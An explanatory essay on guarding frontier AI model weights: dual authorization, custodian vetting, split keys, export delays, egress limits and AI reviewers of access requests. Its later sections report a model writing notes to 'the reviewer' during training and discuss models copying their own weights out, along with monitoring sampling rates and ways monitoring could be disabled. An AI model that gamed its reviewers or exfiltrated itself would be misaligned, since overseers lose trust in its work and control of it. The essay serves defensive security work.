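These controls reduce the number of people a company has to trust with its weights, but they give more power to those who remain. If a reviewer signs a program that hides weights in its output, the accelerator will run it like any other. If someone adds a compromised configuration to the key server's list, the server will send it the key. And if someone raises the egress limit from one megabit to ten gigabits per second, a theft that would have taken 93 days takes 13 minutes.

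Such approvals would be much rarer than requests for sessions, but a mistake in one could do more damage, because a signed program may run thousands of times before anyone looks at it again, whereas a session closes after four hours. Reading a program is a better check than reading a requester's reason for wanting access, but reviewers can still miss problems. The freelance developers in the 2013 code-review experiment missed about two-thirds of the flaws, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

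The AI company also has to trust the accelerator manufacturer, which puts the identity key in each chip and signs its built-in software. Someone who corrupted a chip at the factory, where the AI company has no approver, could get around every later check. For the encrypted connections between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one is unlikely to expose the data. A company can't protect its accelerators in the same way, because the weights have to be unencrypted inside whichever chip is using them.

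Approval to raise the egress limit may be the most tempting of these for a thief to seek, because companies will often have an honest reason to raise it. A company that has just finished training a model wants to get it to customers quickly, and the limit prevents that. The approver will therefore expect a request to move a very large file, and a thief's request can look the same.

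## Redesigning the approvals that remain

Signed programs and egress limits can let most routine work on weights proceed without human approval. People still have to decide when someone may read or move the weights or change the controls. A company will face far fewer of these decisions, so it can take more time over each one and use better information.

### Sorting operations by what a mistake would cost

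The table sorts operations on weights into three groups and gives one possible set of rules for each. The times are illustrative.

| | Routine jobs | Plaintext access and exports | Changes to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Answering customers, standard checks on a checkpoint | Debugging that no signed tool can do, sending a model to a new data center | Raising the egress limit, changing who can sign programs |
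| Who approves | Two code reviewers, once per program | A technical peer and a custodian from another team | Two custodians, neither of whom proposed the change |
| What they see | The code, the settings that researchers may change, and the most data it can send out | The exact files, the destination, the planned commands and the requester's recent requests | The old and new settings, and how fast weights could leave under each |
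| How long it lasts | Until the job ends; the signature expires after 90 days | One four-hour session or one transfer | A few hours, after which the old setting returns automatically |
| After a refusal | The program does not run, and its author can revise it | Nothing opens, and any later approver sees the refusal | The old setting stays |

For routine jobs, reviewers judge and sign the program once instead of judging every person who wants to run it. The machine blocks unsigned programs, so colleagues don't have to refuse them. Signatures should expire because a harmless program may become dangerous when other parts of the system change.

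The researcher with the damaged checkpoint would start in the first group, with a signed diagnostic tool. If the tool found the fault, nobody would need plaintext access. If it did not, the researcher could request a session, and the approvers would have the tool's report as evidence that did not come from the requester.

The two people who approve plaintext access should answer different questions, and either can refuse. The technical peer can judge whether the work requires reading the weights. The custodian, a specially vetted person whose job includes approving operations on weights, can check that the requester really sent the request and has not made several similar ones that month. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's, as the radiologists did, so that their mistakes are less correlated.

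Changes to the controls need the most care, because one wrong approval can weaken every other protection. NIST, the US standards agency, includes an optional rule for such changes in its catalog of security controls. Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces the rule, which requires two people to authorize changes to whichever parts of a system the organization selects. The approval screen should also show what the change would do. "Raise the limit to ten gigabits per second" could pass for routine maintenance, so approvers are less likely to agree without thinking if the screen reads "allow the whole model to leave in 13 minutes instead of 93 days."

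The company can often avoid raising the general limit by having approvers permit one encrypted file to go to one named machine. A thief would then have to name a destination, which a custodian can check against a list of the company's own sites.

Only changes that loosen a control should require two approvals. Any one member of the security staff should be able to close a session, lower the egress limit or cancel an export, since the worst result of a mistake is lost time.

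These rules protect little if many people can reach the weights without approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but did not say how many remained. It also reported that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

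### Custodians, rotation and split keys

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) calls its version of two-person approval "dual authorization". It lets each company choose which commands need it, but emphasizes operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. At least one custodian must take part in any authorization for an operation on weights.

This wording would allow a technical peer and a custodian to approve a request together, but it leaves unclear whether a custodian who requests access can also count as the required custodian. If so, an ordinary teammate could supply the other approval, and nobody else with special vetting would check the request. A company should therefore require approval from a custodian other than the requester.

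The draft also quotes NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties, so that two people find it harder to collude. The benefit depends on how the rotation works. Suppose a thief has recruited one of ten custodians. On a weekly rota, the thief only has to wait for the accomplice's turn. If software picks a custodian at random for each request, the thief has a 10% chance of getting the accomplice, but a thief who can withdraw the request and try again has a 52% chance within seven attempts. The software should therefore send a repeated request back to the same custodian. (The numbers are illustrative.)

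Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways a company can enforce dual authorization. It can use approval software that waits for both people, which is simple, but an administrator who controls the software may be able to skip a step. It can also split the key that decrypts the weights, so that no one person has enough information to use it.

A company can split a key between two custodians by giving each a number that reveals nothing on its own. This is better than cutting the key in half, which would let each custodian know half of it. Suppose the key is the single digit 7. The company gives one custodian a random digit, such as 4, and gives the other 3. To recover the key, they add their digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. The custodian who has the 4 knows nothing about the key, since the other digit could be anything from 0 to 9. A real key is far longer, but the company can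 split it the same way.

If either custodian lost a digit, the company would lose the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, so any two custodians can recover the key, while one point fits a different line for every possible key. (Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic to ensure that one point gives no clue at all.)

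The company should also combine the parts of the key only inside protected hardware, such as the accelerator that will use the weights. If two custodians type their parts into an ordinary computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy the complete key. A split key guarantees that two people take part, but they may not understand what they are approving, just as Bybit's three signers did not understand what they were signing.

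### Who can become a custodian

The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary corporate access to level 5 for custodians. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modeled on the SF-86, the form used for US security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

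The obligations also grow with the level. Employees at level 3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at level 4 also give notice of travel. Custodians accept some restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only custodians may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present there at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest private companies could feasibly come to government clearance, but they list whether it is strong enough as an open question. The limits of private vetting are one of their reasons for requiring dual authorization. Dual authorization helps if one bad custodian gets through, but it helps less if a state has learned how to get people past the screening, because the state could place two custodians.

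*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes impostors who got IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and judges most technology companies' background checks insufficient against capable, state-aligned groups. Companies can't simply buy government security clearances for their staff. According to RAND, a government agency has to sponsor each applicant, and the applicant's duties must require classified information.

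State law can also make vetting harder. Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that orders certain background reports from an outside firm must tell the applicant what it is investigating and let them request a copy. A suspected spy could therefore read the employer's report on them, which would leave it of little use. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

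In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by vetting personnel. According to Just Security, when vetting personnel the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that companies might need government help to reach the two highest levels of protection for their secret research methods. Methods are harder to contain than weights because employees can remember them.

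Government vetting would still miss some people. John Walker and Edward Snowden both held clearances.

Strict vetting can also shrink the pool of experts. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to research that Just Security cites. The publication recommends examining a person's contacts and conduct instead of ruling people out by nationality, and reserving the strictest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. These are roughly the people in the table's second and third groups. If signed jobs replace most plaintext access, a company can limit the demanding checks to a few dozen people.

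Relying on a small group of custodians is risky, because the company may suddenly lose some of them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had to shut its foreign employees out of both models until the government lifted the rule on June 30. A company whose custodians were mostly foreign nationals might have had too few left to approve anything.

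### A wait before weights leave

A pause before payment saved most of the money that thieves tried to take from Bangladesh's central bank. A company can similarly delay every approved export of weights, for instance by 72 hours. Nothing leaves during the delay, so anyone who spots a mistake can undo it completely. If people catch half of all wrongly approved exports during the delay, the recoverable fraction for exports rises from zero to 50%.

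A waiting period before an export helps only if somebody uses the time to check the request. The system could ask the requester to confirm the export on a separate device, which would expose an attacker who had taken over the account. Staff at the destination could confirm that they are expecting a model. The system could also notify every custodian and let any of them stop the transfer. A thief with a convincing story and a real destination might pass all these checks, so the wait protects best against hijacked accounts and forged requests.

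For planned exports, the delay should cause little disruption. A company usually knows weeks ahead that it will send a new model to a data center, so it can submit the request early. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves already go by encrypted drive. The company could ship the drive during the wait and release the key only after verifying that the receiving machines are running approved software. If the drive disappeared on the way, the company would withhold the key.

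No leading AI company appears to have published a waiting period for exports, so there is no evidence yet of how well one works or how often staff would try to avoid it.

Some requests cannot wait three days. Under the NIST guidance in the draft, organizations should consider the danger of requiring two approvals when protecting public safety or the environment requires an immediate response. With weights, a single person should be able to take most emergency actions anyway, such as shutting down a service. An exception might be a flood at a data center that holds the only copy of a new checkpoint.

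An emergency route could skip the wait but keep both approvers, and permit transfers only to another of the company's own enclaves. If it allowed exports anywhere, a thief would have a reason to fake an emergency. The route should alert all custodians as soon as anyone uses it. The next day, someone who wasn't involved should review what happened and check whether the emergency was real. This review can identify a thief, though it can't bring back a stolen copy, and it discourages honest staff from using the route for convenience.

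A crashed training run is the hardest case for a 72-hour wait. At $3 an hour for each chip, 10,000 idle chips would cost $2.16 million, so managers would press for an exception every time. But debugging a run doesn't require sending its weights anywhere, so a company can apply the wait only to exports and keep signed tools and two approvers available day and night for crashes.

### Using AI to check requests and records

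An AI reviewer can read every request, follow every session as it happens and add up a researcher's transfers over a year. People do these tasks badly because nearly everything they read is harmless. The AI can also compare what someone said they would do with what they are doing.

Anthropic already uses Claude for this kind of comparison on code. In May 2025 Anthropic said Claude was helping to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck small updates to changes people had already approved. By February 2026 a Claude model was looking for common errors, obvious security flaws and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effect. According to Anthropic, people still reviewed code before it entered shared repositories. Automatic tests also checked certain fixed rules, such as that two particular machines could not exchange network traffic.

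A test of this kind is narrower than an AI reviewer but harder to get past with a persuasive argument. If a company can state a rule exactly, such as "this program may send out no more than one megabyte", it should check the rule with a test and reserve the AI reviewer for questions that need judgment.

The central records that Anthropic plans to have by January 2027 would go much further. AI would search them for worrying behavior by insiders, security threats, and signs that somebody has manipulated a model's training. The company has already given a model broad access for a different purpose. The Next Web reported that an instance of Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code to review the company's August risk report.

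Such records would reveal patterns that a single approver cannot see, like a thief's requests spread over several months. They would also help a thief by showing where the weights are and who can approve access to them, so access to the records needs to be limited too.

Speed also matters. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), OpenAI uses one of its most capable reasoning models to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. That is quick for an investigation, but weights can be stolen in less time over a fast connection, so an AI reviewer of this kind also needs an egress limit.

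Monitoring everything is expensive, so companies often sample. Anthropic's August report gave sampling rates of 25% for high-impact actions by common coding agents and 0.2% for other internal traffic in which models used tools, according to ai.rud.is. The monitor also read earlier parts of a record, so later checks could catch some actions that sampling had missed. About 50 records a week went to people for review. There were simple ways to disable the monitoring, according to the report. Requests for plaintext access are much rarer, so a company could check every one.

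When Anthropic used automated monitors to find faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. For requests involving weights, a custodian who overrules a warning could be required to explain why in writing, and a second custodian could read the explanation before the session opens.

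When approvers see the AI's opinion probably matters as well. An approver who first reads "no problems found" is much like a nurse whose colleague has just announced the dose. A company could show the AI's report only after the approver has recorded a decision, and then let the approver reconsider.

### When the reviewer is a model too

Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same things, so requiring approval from both adds much less protection than requiring it from two independent reviewers. The same problem arises when a model reviews programs that a closely related model wrote. A company could reduce the problem by using a model from another developer, but unless it ran that model on its own machines, it would be sending details of its security to a competitor.

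Anthropic justified trusting Claude to assess Claude mainly by citing dozens of hours of human review of the evaluating models' work. It also noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had consistently behaved as expected in real use. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence about a model that would behave differently only in rare, important cases, such as a request to export its own weights.

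Models can also learn to write for whoever is checking them. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks. A human thief might likewise add text to a request or a program to sway an AI reviewer.

A model that guards its own weights may have a conflict of interest. If it had developed the goal of running outside the company's control, it would be deciding whether to release its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues classify models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider, but leave measures specific to them for a later version of the standard.

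The company can limit the damage from a faulty or disloyal AI reviewer by letting it block requests but never approve them. The reviewer could still fail to stop a bad request, but the thief would also have to get past two people. Changes to the reviewer's instructions or the model it runs on should count as changes to the controls and need approval from two custodians.

### What the new system would cost in staff

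Such a system could require fewer staff hours for approvals, even with longer reviews. In the earlier example, reading 10,000 requests a year at five minutes each takes 833 hours. If 95% of them become signed jobs, 500 remain. An approver could spend 30 minutes on each, six times as long as before, and the total would fall to 250 hours.

That leaves out the time needed to review the signed programs. The full cost is:

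hours = remaining requests × hours per request + programs × review hours per program

Suppose the 9,500 routine jobs use 100 different programs, and each program takes one reviewer four hours to check. This adds 400 hours and brings the total to 650, still below the original 833. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Assumptions | Remaining requests | Code review | Total |
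|---|---|---|---|
| 95% signed, 100 programs, one person per decision | 250 hours | 400 hours | 650 hours |
| The same, with two people per decision | 500 hours | 800 hours | 1,300 hours |
| 95% signed, 300 programs, one person per decision | 250 hours | 1,200 hours | 1,450 hours |
| 80% signed, 100 programs, one person per decision | 1,000 hours | 400 hours | 1,400 hours |

With one person per decision, the new system saves time only if it needs fewer than about 146 programs. The most important assumption is therefore how often researchers reuse each program. In the first row, researchers run each program 95 times a year on average. If every job needed its own program, reviewers would spend 38,000 hours a year on code, which is full-time work for about 20 people.

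The share of work that researchers can do with signed tools matters nearly as much. If it falls below about 83%, the remaining requests take longer than the old system did, even without counting the time spent reviewing code.

Even so, every total in the table is less than one full-time job, which is very little work to protect weights worth $100 million. Having two people make each decision would probably be worth the extra hours. The approvers would also raise fewer false alarms. If they still flagged 60% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones, and the year's one thief had to request plaintext access, about 11% of their flags would be correct, up from 0.6%.

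Waiting could also cost less, as long as signed jobs start immediately. At the earlier figure of $500 an hour, 10,000 one-hour waits cost $5 million a year, while 500 eight-hour waits cost $2 million.

The largest loss is likely to be the researchers' own time. If each of the 200 researchers loses an hour a week because a signed tool is clumsier than typing commands, the company loses 10,000 hours a year, several times any total in the table. A company could estimate this loss before changing anything by recording the commands researchers use in their sessions for a month and counting how many sessions a few well-made tools could have replaced.
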